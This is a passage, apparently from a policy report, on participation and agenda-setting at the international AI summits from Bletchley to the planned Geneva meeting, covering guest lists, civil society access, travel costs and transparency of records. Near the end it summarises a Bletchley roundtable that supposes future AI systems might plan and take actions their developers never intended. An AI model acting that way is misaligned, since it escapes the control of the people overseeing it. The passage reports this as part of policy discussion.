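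The list supports him on that point, because it includes both the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI systems, and the Centre for AI Safety, which is best known for its warnings about human extinction. But the unions' complaint was about the range of affected groups, and Mian's answer dealt mostly with the range of opinions among experts.

The hosts also offered people without invitations some ways to contribute. In October they held four official events, with the Alan Turing Institute, the British Academy, techUK and the Royal Society, and promised that the results would feed into planning. The Royal Society's event took place on 25 October, only a week before the summit. All four partners already had places on the summit's guest list. Other events followed because of demand, and members of the public could put questions to Clifford on X and to the Technology Secretary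 on LinkedIn.

The small venue is a doubtful excuse for the choice of guests. If about 150 people did attend, the limit of 100 was somewhat flexible. Even within a fixed limit, the organisers could have invited a union official instead of a second representative from Google. The better defence is that the summit focused on misuse and loss of control, subjects on which a union has no obvious expertise. But Clifford told MPs that the summit also discussed the risks of integrating AI into society. In one roundtable demonstration, a model gave less ambitious advice when there were cues that the user was working class, a problem on which a workers' organisation would have had relevant views.

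Some civil society guests who attended the summit made much the same criticism in a joint statement, *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), which the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) published on the summit's first day. Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* attributed the statement to 11 organisations, but the published text lists seven organisations and five individuals as signatories. The organisations include the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now and the Algorithmic Justice League. The individuals include Alondra Nelson, Chinasa Okolo and Deborah Raji, who have all since written or spoken about later summits.

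Civil society participants wanted governments to regulate AI systems already in use, with enforceable rules instead of voluntary promises, and to keep the research behind those rules independent of the industry. They also wrote that the hosts had invited "only a small subset" of the civil society organisations working on AI, so their views were those of "a limited few" and could not represent the communities affected. They asked in particular for more people from outside the Global North.

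The attendees' statement is stronger evidence than the open letter in one respect, because its signatories had nothing to gain from exaggerating their own exclusion. The two groups also overlapped, as AI Now and Mozilla signed the letter although both were on the guest list. But only about a quarter of the entries under "academia and civil society" have a signatory to the statement. The others may have disagreed with it or not been asked to sign.

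### Seoul, and a conference in San Francisco

The Seoul summit had much less room for outsiders than Bletchley. The UK Government's list of participants has 18 companies and related bodies, nine bodies from academia and civil society, 20 governments and three multilateral organisations. If the list is complete, industry had twice as many entries as academia and civil society at Seoul, after having slightly fewer at Bletchley.

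Three of the nine are universities or academic institutes (the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, Mila and Seoul National University) and one is a state body, the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Carnegie Endowment are think tanks, Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute are AI safety groups, and Humane Intelligence is a non-profit that tests AI systems for social harms. The list again includes no trade union, and this time it also has no organisation that is mainly a rights group. Six of the nine were also on the Bletchley list, so past attendance seems to have helped. The organisers used the headings loosely. The Technology Innovation Institute was listed under academia and civil society at the first summit and under industry at the second.

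Neither list comes with selection criteria, apart from Clifford's rule for companies. The fullest official statement of criteria is for a smaller event that followed from Seoul. Companies that signed safety commitments there promised to publish safety frameworks, which set out what level of risk a developer would consider intolerable and how it will stay below that level. To help them, Britain's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, organised a conference near San Francisco on 21 and 22 November 2024 with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The AI Security Institute's *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks* (2024) announced an invite-only event for about 100 people.

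The day after the announcement, someone used Britain's Freedom of Information Act to ask how the organisers were choosing the guests. In its *Response* (2024) of 27 September, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said the primary audience was company employees putting the commitments into practice, and the secondary audience was researchers in related fields, such as risk modelling. It withheld individuals' names as personal data. The requester wrote back that many researchers fit that description, and asked for the actual criteria and the names of the organisations.

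The second *Response* (2024) from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, dated 7 October, contained more detail on how guests were chosen. Researchers needed a record of high-quality work on the conference's topics, and the organisers looked for "hands on experience" of the technical work under discussion in all guests. The conference was closed and had a capacity of 90. Anyone interested could ask for a place only by writing to an email address at the Centre for the Governance of AI.

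The department also named 44 organisations, which appear to be the researchers' employers. It called them "signatories to the commitments", but this must be a mistake, because the list includes the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the University of York. Many are AI safety groups or companies that test models. The list also includes AI Now, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla, but no trade unions. A preference for technical experience evidently did not exclude the industry's critics, provided they worked for an organisation with experts on the subject.

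This preference made sense for most of the conference. The organisers asked for papers on how to test models, how to prevent their theft and where current tests fall short, and a guest without technical knowledge could have contributed little. But the call for papers also asked who should set the thresholds for intolerable risk and what information companies should share with the public. Those questions concern who bears a risk and who may impose it on them, and experience of running safety tests does not especially qualify anyone to answer them. A smaller, separate session on those two questions, with different guests, would not have disrupted the technical work.

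### More places in Paris and New Delhi

France raised attendance at the AI Action Summit to over 1,000, but civil society still had trouble getting in. In *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts but limited opportunities* (2025), written for DFRLab, a research lab at the Atlantic Council, Konstantinos Komaitis reports that civil society organisations found it extremely difficult to get a ticket, although the hosts had particularly emphasised their participation. He says governments did not deal directly with other participants on the first day and met behind closed doors on the second. He does not say how many organisations applied or how many the hosts turned away, so the scale of the problem is unclear.

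A few outsiders got much closer to the leaders than that. The evening before the American Vice-President's speech, President Emmanuel Macron gave a private working dinner at his official residence for heads of government, company executives and a select audience. Nelson, who had signed the critical statement at Bletchley, was one of the invited speakers, according to Tech Policy Press. But she had worked in the White House and held a chair at a famous institute, and very few critics of the industry have a similar record.

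Most of the 600,000 participants recorded in New Delhi were probably not delegates like the guests at Bletchley. Digital India (2026), a government site, describes them as in-person attendees and counts more than 900,000 live-stream views separately. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said at the closing press conference that more than 500,000 people had visited the exhibition, where companies and start-ups showed their products (News On AIR, *India AI Impact Summit 2026 concludes with strong global endorsement*, 2026).

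The number of separate people is also uncertain. On the opening day, Republic's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 Registers Over 2.5 Lakh Participants* (2026) reported over 250,000 (2.5 lakh) registrations. Oneindia's *AI Impact Summit 2026 Oversubscribed* (2026) reported that the organisers later paused registration after more than 300,000 people had signed up. For the total to reach 600,000, either about 300,000 more people registered afterwards or the organisers counted some visitors once for each day they came. Even the lowest figure is thousands of times larger than Bletchley's. Oneindia also reports that most of the visitors were young.

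On 19 February, the day the organisers kept civil society out, the summit officially closed to general visitors for restricted sessions, and the government extended the event by a day to relieve crowding, according to Outlook Business' *India AI Impact Summit Extended Till February 21; Here's Why* (2026). The closure seems to have applied to everyone without special admission. Security for so many heads of government could explain why the public was excluded, but not why company executives could attend and civil society representatives could not.

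Alanoca and Okolo report that Nelson objected to the dates as well as to that exclusion. She said the summit coincided with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, so many people from China and elsewhere in East Asia, and many Muslims, had to choose between attending and being with their families or observing their religion. Audience members at her panel remarked that there were few Chinese participants. The Lunar New Year is a plausible reason, though relations between India and China could also have kept people away.

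Alanoca and Okolo add that the organisers put this panel, the only one of the summit with all-women speakers, in a distant room in the last session of the last day. A group given a poor slot may count as having taken part even if few people hear it. Still, this panel gave its other speakers a chance to influence two officials. Digital Watch's record of the session, *Global Perspectives on Openness and Trust in AI* (2026), shows that the head of India's competition authority and Macron's special envoy for AI were also on it.

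In the same record, Nelson also praised the summit for bringing in students, "aunties" and other members of the community, which she said most conferences do not do, and called this revolutionary. She seems to have thought that New Delhi was far better than earlier summits at letting the public in, but no better at letting civil society meet the most powerful people. These judgments are compatible because they concern different days and rooms at the summit.

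### The cost of getting there

Participants no longer needed an invitation to register for the New Delhi meeting, but those from abroad still needed a visa, a flight, a hotel room and about a week away from work. A large technology company can send a team and book early, whereas a small rights group in Kenya or Peru may have one person who works on AI and no travel budget. That person may also wait longer for a visa than a citizen of a rich country would. Late schedule changes are also harder for these groups to absorb. Someone with a fixed return flight on 20 February, for example, could not easily stay for the extra day that the organisers added.

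Paying for travel is the most direct remedy, and one project tried it on a modest scale. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, rights groups, investors and academics, runs Multistakeholder Approaches to Participation in AI Governance (MAP-AI) with a research centre at National Law University Delhi. According to the initiative's *MAP-AI at the India AI Impact Summit, 2026*, the project supported travel to the summit for four dozen academic and civil society experts from the Global Majority.

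As well as supporting travel, the project held a forum on 16 February where close to 300 people from universities and civil society could compare their positions. The next day it brought together over 400 people, including officials and company staff, at an official satellite event of the summit. The organisers had also held preparatory meetings in Oslo, Buenos Aires, Cape Town, Barcelona and Geneva, which let some people contribute without travelling to India.

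Four dozen funded people is very few compared with 600,000 visitors, but slightly more than the number of academic and civil society organisations at Bletchley. The money went to people already considered experts, so it widened the range of countries more than the range of occupations. It also moved part of the selection from the host government to the organisations that ran the project. Those organisations had good reason to choose experienced advocates, who could make use of a few days in New Delhi, but a factory worker or a nurse would have been unlikely to qualify.

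Host governments could pay for travel. For the San Francisco conference, the British department expected guests to cover their own costs but would consider helping individual researchers with travel, and perhaps accommodation, if they could not otherwise come. Company employees were not eligible. The department expected to help only a few researchers, who first had to win one of the 90 places.

Who can attend will be a question again in 2027, since Geneva is one of the world's most expensive cities and many participants from poorer countries need a visa for Switzerland. Alanoca and Okolo ask the Swiss organisers to meaningfully support the participants who need it most, and to choose dates when people from different regions can come. Choosing suitable dates costs almost nothing if the organisers check religious and national calendars before booking the venue. Travel support needs a budget,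 and it has to reach people early enough for them to apply for a visa.

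## How the agenda is set

An organisation admitted to a summit can speak only on the subjects the host has put on the programme. A charity concerned about housing algorithms, for example, can do little at a roundtable on biological weapons. Velasco and colleagues observe that the main focus of each AI summit has largely followed the host country's priorities.

### From the host's aims to the final text

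The host government usually starts by announcing its aims, then consults other governments, companies and outside groups. It may also set up working groups to prepare proposals. Officials then use the aims, consultations and any proposals to plan a programme of sessions and speakers. Meanwhile, diplomats negotiate the outcome document, normally from the host's draft.

Suppose a nurses' union wants a summit to discuss mistakes by AI systems in hospitals. Before the host announces its aims, the union needs a contact in the right ministry, and it may not know that officials are already deciding them. During the consultation, it can send a paper or attend an event. If the host appoints it to a working group, it can help write a proposal, but the host decides what happens to the proposal. After the programme comes out, the union can still ask for a speaking slot or offer to run a side event. By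 the last stage, only governments can change the outcome document, so the union has to persuade one of them to propose a sentence.

The union's chances of influencing the agenda shrink as the process goes on because each decision has to fit the earlier ones. If the stated aims cover only frontier AI, an organiser can reject the hospital topic as out of scope without considering whether it matters. Governments can still exert influence on the last day by refusing to sign, and so can a large AI company if the host wants its signature on safety commitments.

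### Eight weeks at Bletchley

On 4 September 2023, eight weeks before the Bletchley summit, the UK Government published five objectives:

- a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and of the need to act
- a process for international collaboration on frontier AI safety, including support for national and international frameworks
- measures that individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer
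- possible joint research on AI safety, including ways to evaluate models and new standards
- a showcase of how safe development would allow people around the world to use AI for good

Four of the five objectives concern safety, and the first three are specifically about frontier AI. The government said the objectives built on initial consultation and evidence-gathering, but it named only one meeting with civil society from that period, a roundtable the Technology Secretary had held the week before, and did not name the groups that attended. Discussions with other countries and some frontier AI companies began in the week of the announcement. The form of the wider engagement was still unconfirmed then, according to techUK's *Government reveals AI Safety Summit Ambitions*.

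| Date in 2023 | Step |
|---|---|
| Week before 4 September | Technology Secretary holds a roundtable with civil society groups |
| 4 September | UK Government publishes the five objectives |
| 25 September | UK Government publishes an introduction to the summit's scope and its plans for engagement |
| 16 October | UK Government publishes the programme |
| 25 October | Royal Society holds its official pre-summit event |
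| 31 October | UK Government updates its summary of the engagement |
| 1–2 November | Summit takes place |

The UK Government counted 24 engagement events, and ministers attended most of them. Besides the four partners in the official October events, it named the British Standards Institution and the Founders Forum, a network of technology entrepreneurs. All six are British, and officials said the purpose was to hear the widest range of domestic voices. There were also roundtables for chief executives, venture capital firms and think tanks. The organisers held separate discussions with foreign governments and international bodies.

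People at these events raised several risks beyond frontier AI, including deepfakes, financial crime, biased decisions and job losses. Officials nevertheless wrote that participants "broadly agreed" with the risks chosen for the summit. They also cautioned that a view in their summary might come from many participants or only one, and should not be read as a majority or consensus view. They added that the events were not used to find out whether participants shared a position, so they had no way to show that the participants as a group supported the agenda.

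By the time of these events, the consultation could do little to change the objectives. The government had called its process "iterative and consultative", suggesting that the list might change. But ministers told the UK Parliament that the objectives would frame the discussion up to and at the summit, and the British chair used them, word for word, to organise the UK Government's closing statement on 2 November. The open letter from unions and campaigners came eight weeks after the objectives, too late to influence much.

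The consultation could still have affected individual sessions. The UK Government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) says the summit would leave wider social risks to existing processes, such as Britain's white paper on AI regulation, to avoid duplicating that work. Yet Clifford later told MPs that guests had discussed the risks of integrating AI into society. Outside pressure may have led to that discussion, or officials may have planned it from the start. The Royal Society's event probably didn't affect the list of sessions, since the programme is dated nine days earlier.

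The events may have influenced one other decision. Participants asked for a clearer picture of the evidence on AI risks, and the summary recommends a synthesis of research from around the world. The ministers at Bletchley commissioned such a scientific report two days after officials last updated the summary. But the first objective had pointed in the same direction since September, so the events may only have added support for an idea the hosts already liked.

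In the organisers' defence, they had only a few months to prepare the first summit of its kind. Fixed aims helped them get 28 countries to agree to one declaration, and British organisations were the easiest to reach quickly. Consulting outsiders before setting the objectives would have given them more influence, but it might have delayed the summit.

### Safety, action, impact

The agenda widened after Bletchley. Velasco and colleagues distinguish three possible scopes for a summit. The first covers only the governance of advanced AI, as Bletchley mostly did. The second adds the benefits of advanced AI, such as faster scientific discovery, and how more people could share in them, which is roughly what Seoul covered. The third includes AI questions that have no special connection to the most capable systems, as Paris did. For example, a summit with the second scope would cover how the most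 capable models make misinformation worse, while one with the third could cover misinformation in general.

The summits' official name changed from the AI Safety Summit in Britain to the AI Action Summit in France and the AI Impact Summit in India. Switzerland has dropped the descriptive word, and its officials told ThePrint that they had chosen "Geneva AI Summit" to suit the ideals of inclusivity and neutrality.

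Each theme had advantages for its host. Britain had expertise in AI safety and wanted recognition for it. Officials called the country an "AI superpower" in their summary of the pre-summit events, and reported that businesses had suggested the summit could strengthen its lead in developing safe models. France has a prominent AI developer, Mistral, so it had an obvious interest in making innovation a large part of the agenda, alongside the risks.

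India presented its summit as the first in the Global South. According to Hickok and colleagues, the New Delhi declaration stressed national sovereignty over AI, access to computing and other resources, and innovation that meets local needs. Apar Gupta, founding director of the Indian digital rights group Internet Freedom Foundation, saw a domestic motive as well. In *India’s ‘AI Impact Summit’ Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (2026), he argued that the government wanted to show Prime Minister Narendra Modi as a global leader and turn that image into national pride. He also saw the politics of the Hindu majority in the government's choice of Sanskrit names for the summit's three themes ("sutras") and seven tracks ("chakras"). Both explanations can be true, since wider access to AI can matter a great deal to poorer countries and also help an Indian prime minister at home.

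The wider agenda added jobs, rights and economic development. Many more countries and organisations have experience with these subjects than with testing frontier models, but including them left less room for frontier risk. Velasco and colleagues, writing before the Paris summit, wanted advanced AI to remain the core subject because they knew of no other forum devoted to it. Several of them work for AI safety organisations, so they were defending their own field, but they could still be right that no other forum filled this role.

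Rights advocates, who had objected to Bletchley's focus on extreme risks, did not get what they wanted from the change either. Hickok and colleagues write that the New Delhi declaration "falls short of addressing human rights". People who fear losing control of the most dangerous systems and people who fear discrimination or surveillance can therefore both find the same agenda too narrow.

More sessions would help only up to a point. A host with a large venue can run a panel on loss of control at the same time as one on hospital software, but a minister can attend only one of them. A forum also usually produces just one main declaration, and all the signatories have to accept every topic in it. The more topics the drafters add, the more often they have to settle for general wording.

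The choice of agenda depends partly on what other forums are doing. If the British government was right that other processes were already dealing with the wider social risks, a summit on frontier risk left fairly little uncovered. But those processes may not have achieved much, and many of the workers and communities missing from Bletchley may have had no more say in them. Frontier risk can also move to a different forum. Libnanews' *Sicurezza internazionale dell'AI* (2026) reported that President Macron had gathered governments and seven companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, at a remote meeting outside the summit series. On 9 November 2026, they backed a call for independent evaluations of models, covering both malicious use and loss of control. If that report is accurate, a host can still discuss frontier risk with a small group of its own choosing.

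### Who organised the sessions in New Delhi

Gupta analysed the organisers of the 793 public events on the New Delhi summit's programme. He found that government bodies, including the national technology ministry and the IT departments of several states, were involved in about 40 per cent of them. Multinational companies and industry associations accounted for another 35 per cent. That leaves about 200 events with other organisers, such as universities, charities and international bodies. Many more outsiders could run a session in New Delhi than could attend at Bletchley, but government and industry still organised about three-quarters of the events.

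Gupta published the analysis on 15 February 2026, the day before the summit opened, so he was counting planned events. He does not provide the data or explain how he classified the organisers. He might have counted a panel run jointly by a ministry and a rights group as the government's. The percentages also give the same weight to a small panel and a meeting of heads of government. They are useful as a rough picture of who filled the programme, but others would need the list of events to check them.

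His keyword count is much weaker. He calls it rough and gives no numbers. He writes that words such as "innovation", "growth" and "productivity" "saturate the agenda", while "human rights", "surveillance", "discrimination" and "caste" are mostly absent from the titles of the high-level plenaries. The first claim seems to cover the whole agenda, and the second only the plenary titles. Titles are also a poor guide to what speakers say. A session on "inclusive growth" could be mainly about discrimination, and a company could use one on "accountability" to promote its products.

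Gupta's better evidence is the structure of the programme, which included a roundtable for chief executives and a plenary for leaders, but no event of similar prominence for trade unions, human rights defenders or marginalised communities. Readers can check this in the programme without relying on his classification. A union could have applied to run one of the hundreds of smaller sessions, but that would not have given it the same access to heads of government.

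Before the summit, the Indian government also set up working groups and expert engagement groups, and it accredited preparatory events that other organisations ran. It published the working groups' results on the IndiaAI website. Hickok and colleagues, whose own event in New Delhi was part of this process, think the process did little to connect the discussions among academics and civil society with decisions on the main agenda and the outcomes. They do not name the groups' members or identify any passage in the declaration that outside participants changed.

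The gradual opening of the summits has been credited with helping to bring equity, sovereignty and inclusivity into the international discussion. That would mean wider participation influenced the subjects discussed, though not necessarily the text of the declaration. The Indian government also wanted these themes, however, so it is difficult to separate the participants' influence from its own. An outsider could compare the working groups' published results with the declaration, but a close match might only mean that the groups had followed the government's priorities.

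France had tried something similar for the Paris summit, with a steering committee that included members from outside government, working groups and a public consultation. Hickok and colleagues say the working groups' impact varied. They also point out that the Indian hosts "granted" civil society its place without negotiating the terms.

Hickok and colleagues propose "mingled tracks", in which officials, companies and civil society would work on the same questions in the same sessions. They also want a standard procedure for collecting and combining contributions, as some internet governance forums already have. The procedure would probably give participants more influence than the shared sessions would. A small organisation that knew the deadline and who would receive its proposal could prepare it in time and, if the organisers rejected it, ask them why.

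### Taking the agenda out of one host's hands

Velasco and colleagues set out four ways to decide a summit's agenda. The first is the present system, in which the host government leads. This makes one government clearly responsible, lets it respond to new problems and gives it a strong reason to make its summit succeed. But the subjects may change from year to year, and a host can drop work that earlier hosts started.

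In parallel workstreams, groups of companies, researchers or civil society would develop their own recommendations alongside the government track and pass them to the main summit. The G20 works this way, and France did much the same for the Paris summit. A group could keep working on one subject even if the next host chose another theme. But the groups cost money to run, they can work in isolation from one another, and ministers may still ignore their recommendations.

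Under coordinated succession, three consecutive hosts would agree on a shared 18-month framework, within which each would keep some priorities of its own. The model comes from the European Union, where countries that hold the rotating presidency plan together in groups of three. Charities and smaller governments would know the main topics well in advance. But the hosts would have less freedom to react to events, and the most powerful of the three could dominate the others.

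The fourth model is an international steering committee that sets priorities for several summits. It could include experts and civil society, but Velasco and colleagues warn that this achieves little if their membership is only token. They mention the Global Partnership on AI, which France and Canada launched in 2018, as a body that has used such a committee.

The memo's proposal mixes the last two models. Its overview recommends coordinated succession, but the detailed chapter gives more power to a committee drawn from Track 1, the proposed core group of leading AI countries. The committee would keep a multi-year roadmap, with advice from experts, and would set the agenda on advanced AI. The host would set the agenda for Track 2 and have the final say over what its summit produced. Civil society organisations could advise on the advanced AI agenda, but neither they nor most of the world's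 governments would have a vote on it.

The 18-month framework also made more sense when the summits were about six months apart, as Bletchley and Seoul were. New Delhi and Geneva are sixteen months apart. At that pace, three hosts would have to plan nearly three years ahead, and by the end "frontier AI" may refer to very different systems.

Each model would probably favour some subjects over others. Coordinated succession protects a topic only if the hosts care about it. France, India and Switzerland, for example, could easily have agreed on a broad three-summit agenda with little about frontier risk. A committee of countries with advanced AI industries or strong regulators would be more likely to keep frontier risk as the top priority. Parallel workstreams offer the best chance to a subject that no powerful government supports, but do the least to make leaders discuss it.

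Some hosts already cooperate informally. In January 2026 the Swiss government said it had worked closely with India on its preparations (NDTV Profit, *Switzerland To Host 2027 Edition Of AI Global Summit*, 2026). In February the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, said he looked forward to working with the United Arab Emirates, which is due to host in 2028 (Digital Watch, *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit*, 2026). Neither report mentions a shared list of topics.

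### The preparations for Geneva

The next summit will take place at Palexpo, an exhibition centre in Geneva, on 21 and 22 June 2027. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a page that Switzerland's Federal Office of Communications (BAKOM) published on 14 August, gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The summit has two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. "Safe use" could include frontier risk, but neither priority mentions it.

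The Swiss government, the Federal Council, chose Fabiola Gianotti, a physicist who led the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, as its Delegate for the Geneva AI Summit 2027. She will coordinate the preparations and help to shape the summit's focus and possible outcomes, while the department responsible for communications leads the work within the administration. The main event should cost about 6 million Swiss francs, and sponsors may contribute. The Federal Council promised in *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) that sponsors' money would not influence the official agenda or the political outcomes, but it did not explain how anyone outside could check this.

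Switzerland began consulting outsiders much earlier than Britain had. On 1 April 2026, over fourteen months before the summit, the AI conference GenAI Zürich and the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace held a roundtable with 42 participants and also collected 55 written submissions. Two Swiss ambassadors helped to moderate, and the organisers prepared GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) for a government consultation meeting in Bern twelve days later. Participation was still narrow. The roundtable was by invitation, and in its *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap*, GenAI Zürich asked people to apply only if they held a conference ticket. Most participants came from Swiss universities, companies and public bodies, and none represented a trade union. The organisers acknowledged that their findings were not statistically representative.

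The first question to contributors reflected Switzerland's national interest. Ambassador Thomas Schneider of the Federal Office of Communications asked them which Swiss strengths the summit should build on, and then where the world most needed progress. The answers led the organisers to five priority areas: trusted infrastructure, practical tools for governance, AI literacy and adoption, human rights and humanitarian concerns, and help for smaller states. Frontier risk is not among them, although some contributors proposed common methods for evaluating model safety.

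Several contributors wanted the government to be open about how it set the agenda, chose participants and used their contributions. Others asked for the Global South to help design the summit instead of just attending it, and suggested faster visas and financial compensation for people from lower-income countries.

The August decisions match some of these wishes. The government stresses trust and wants partnerships and initiatives that last beyond the summit. The consultation may have influenced this, but the call for submissions already referred to objectives that the government had formulated. However, neither of the August documents mentions human rights. Switzerland Global Enterprise's *Switzerland plans AI summit in Geneva in 2027* (2025) had announced them as one focus of the summit in November 2025, and the consultation supported this. They may return under trustworthy use, but a rights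 group can no longer cite a stated priority when it asks for a session.

Outsiders have more time to influence the agenda than they had before Bletchley. The priorities came out almost a year before the Geneva summit, and BAKOM describes the framework as open enough to take account of new developments. The Road to Geneva series will include events and consultations for governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. The organisers approve the events that carry the official label. C4DT's *AI Sovereignty* (2026) advertises one of these, a conference on 10 November 2026 about dependence on American and Chinese AI. BAKOM says that the series will start discussions before the summit, but it does not say how the results will reach the people who write the programme.

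Some Swiss organisations have a more direct way to influence the summit. The umbrella body digitalswitzerland is coordinating a national AI action plan among public, scientific and business organisations, and expects it to be the central Swiss contribution to the summit (digitalswitzerland's *Switzerland to Host the Global AI Summit 2027 in Geneva*). A company that takes part in the plan can work on something the host intends to present, whereas a charity that runs a Road to Geneva event depends on officials taking up its conclusions.

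Geneva may also do without a leaders' meeting. Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027* reported that the government, to save money, would not hold a session for heads of state and government, though a month earlier NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) had said that world leaders would come. Without leaders there, the organisers would have less reason to close the venue to civil society for a day, as India did. But the summit might attract less political attention, and delegates might need approval from their capitals before agreeing to change the text. The August documents do not give a date for the programme or indicate whether people outside government will see a draft of the outcome document.

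## What outsiders can see

People who were not at a summit depend on what the host publishes, what journalists and guests tell them, and what officials release when someone asks. A host could publish eight kinds of record:

- the criteria for choosing guests, so that a rejected organisation can judge whether the host treated it fairly
- the names of the participants
- the programme
- submissions that organisations sent in beforehand
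- drafts of the outcome document, which readers can compare with the final text
- a record of the discussion
- the outcome document itself
- reports on whether governments and companies have kept earlier promises

| Item | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul 2024 | Paris 2025 | New Delhi 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection criteria | General statements only, from October 2023 | Not established | One general sentence, 7 February 2025 | Open registration for visitors; not established for restricted sessions |
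| Participants | Organisations, 31 October 2023; no individuals | Organisations, in a list updated 13 June 2024; no individuals | Members of preparatory groups, by 7 February 2025; summit guests not established | Not established |
| Programme | 16 October 2023 | Updated 13 June 2024; first date not established | Outline, on a page first published 22 January 2025 | By 15 February 2026 |
| Submissions | Officials' summary of views, 31 October 2023 | Not established | Not established | Working groups' results; date not established |
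| Drafts | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Record of discussion | Summaries, 1–3 November 2023 | Not established | Video; extent not established | Live streams, February 2026 |
| Outcome document | Declaration 1 November, testing plan 2 November 2023 | 21 and 22 May 2024 | February 2025 | 21 February 2026 |
| Progress on earlier promises | None due at a first summit | Spoken updates planned for 21 May 2024; written report not established | Not established | Not established |

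"Not established" does not mean the host kept an item secret. France and India had separate websites for their summits and may have published more there than on their governments' general pages. The official hub for the Seoul summit is the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit 2024* page. It features press releases and an interim scientific report but no account of what the ministers discussed, though a record could exist elsewhere.

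All four hosts published an outcome document. Participating governments also posted the texts. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources put the Seoul documents online two days after the summit, and the Canadian Prime Minister's website has the Paris statement.

The other records matter even when the outcome document is public. In New Delhi, 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed the declaration by 21 February, according to News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then brought the total to 91. But about 118 countries took part, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI*, so roughly 30 seem to have attended without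 endorsing the text. An outsider would need a list of the countries that attended to identify these and ask them why.

Even a published list may be incomplete. The UK Government's programme for the Seoul summit refers to representatives of 30 countries at the ministers' session, but the participants list names only 20 governments, even though officials updated both pages on the same day, three weeks after the summit. The programme may describe a plan that changed, but the discrepancy makes it more likely that the list left out some governments and that participation was broader than it suggests.

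France published more about its preparations. According to a text from the French presidency, reprinted by IEU Monitoring (2025), the steering committee had met five times and more than 500 organisations had attended five civil society meetings. The text referred readers to the summit website for the members of the five contact groups, which prepared the results. It was much vaguer about how France chose its guests. It described the invitations as inclusive, and the guests as people who supported what the summit was promoting and wanted to join the discussion. A rejected organisation could learn little from that description, and a group that opposed what France was promoting might wonder whether it had been eligible at all.

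### The Bletchley guest list

In October 2023 The Citizens, a British non-profit that works on democracy and data rights, asked the technology department several times who would attend the Bletchley summit, which was about two weeks away. The department replied that it was "entirely normal" not to confirm attendees so far in advance, according to Byline Times' *Transparency Seems to Die a Death at the Government’s AI Summit*. These appear to have been ordinary inquiries. A freedom of information request would hardly have helped, because British public bodies normally have twenty working days to answer one, and the government had published even the programme only on 16 October.

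A week before the summit, Alex Davies-Jones, a shadow minister for the opposition Labour Party, also complained that the government was keeping her party "in the dark" about its plans (PoliticsHome, *Labour "Left In The Dark" On Global AI Safety Summit*).

The UK Government published the list of governments and organisations on 31 October, the day before the summit, according to the log of changes to its summit page. Journalists could use the list in their coverage, but it came too late to be of much use to an organisation that wanted to ask for a place or brief a sympathetic guest.

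In November an MP asked for the invitation list and the attendance list. An invitation list would have shown who had declined, so readers could tell whether the government had invited a narrow group or had invited widely and been turned down. The minister, Saqib Bhatti, replied for the UK Government by pointing to the list from 31 October, which he said named the organisations that had attended. Officials had compiled that list before the event, so it could only show who had said they would come.

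On 24 January 2024, Bhatti answered another parliamentary question, this one about the names of the people who had attended. He described the list more accurately, as those who had confirmed beforehand. He said that officials were following data protection procedures and that the government would provide a more detailed list "in due course". The latest date on the government's page of confirmed attendees is still 31 October 2023.

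The government never set out full criteria for the guest list, but before the summit a minister gave one consideration that was not in its briefing. An MP had asked whether BGI Group, a Chinese genomics company, was invited, and the minister replied in writing that the government had "actively considered national security" in choosing partners and guests. The exchange is on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. The reply gives a rough idea of why officials might exclude a company, but not of how they chose among the many organisations that posed no security problem.

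Later requests had better results. In September 2024 someone asked what the summit had cost, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology answered within three weeks that it had spent £27.7 million. Two months before its San Francisco conference, the department also released the selection criteria for that event, a week after someone requested them. Bletchley's organisers could presumably have written similar criteria.

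### Reading one roundtable

The UK government published the conclusions of all eight first-day roundtables that same day, although in the programme it had promised them only by the end of the summit. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) contains these conclusions, in which officials summarised the main points after discussing them with the chairs. Seven companies' safety policies and a discussion paper on frontier risks had also come out in the week before the summit.

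Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister, chaired the third roundtable, which was on loss of control. Its summary has six points. The first two are that present systems are fairly easy to control, and that future ones may plan better and consider actions their developers never intended. The third is that current models pose no existential risk, but that there is too little evidence to rule it out for future ones. The fourth is that it may be suitable to take more substantive action soon, with tighter restrictions on some aspects of frontier development or "potentially even a pause". The fifth is that the value of such measures depends on whether governments could stop "bad actors" from getting round them. The last is that AI should be tested in secure environments and should not be allowed to make some decisions.

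The summary shows that a pause came up at an official meeting to which the hosts had invited both governments and AI companies, and that enforcement was a concern. Readers cannot tell from it who suggested the pause, how many people supported it, whether any company objected, which aspects of development would stop, or for how long. The summary also doesn't list the meeting's attendees, so readers cannot narrow the possibilities down from the 121 bodies at the summit.

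The summary reports only one disagreement, about whether future AI could threaten human survival, and describes it as "among AI researchers" in general. Readers can't tell from this whether the participants disagreed with each other or agreed that experts elsewhere were divided.

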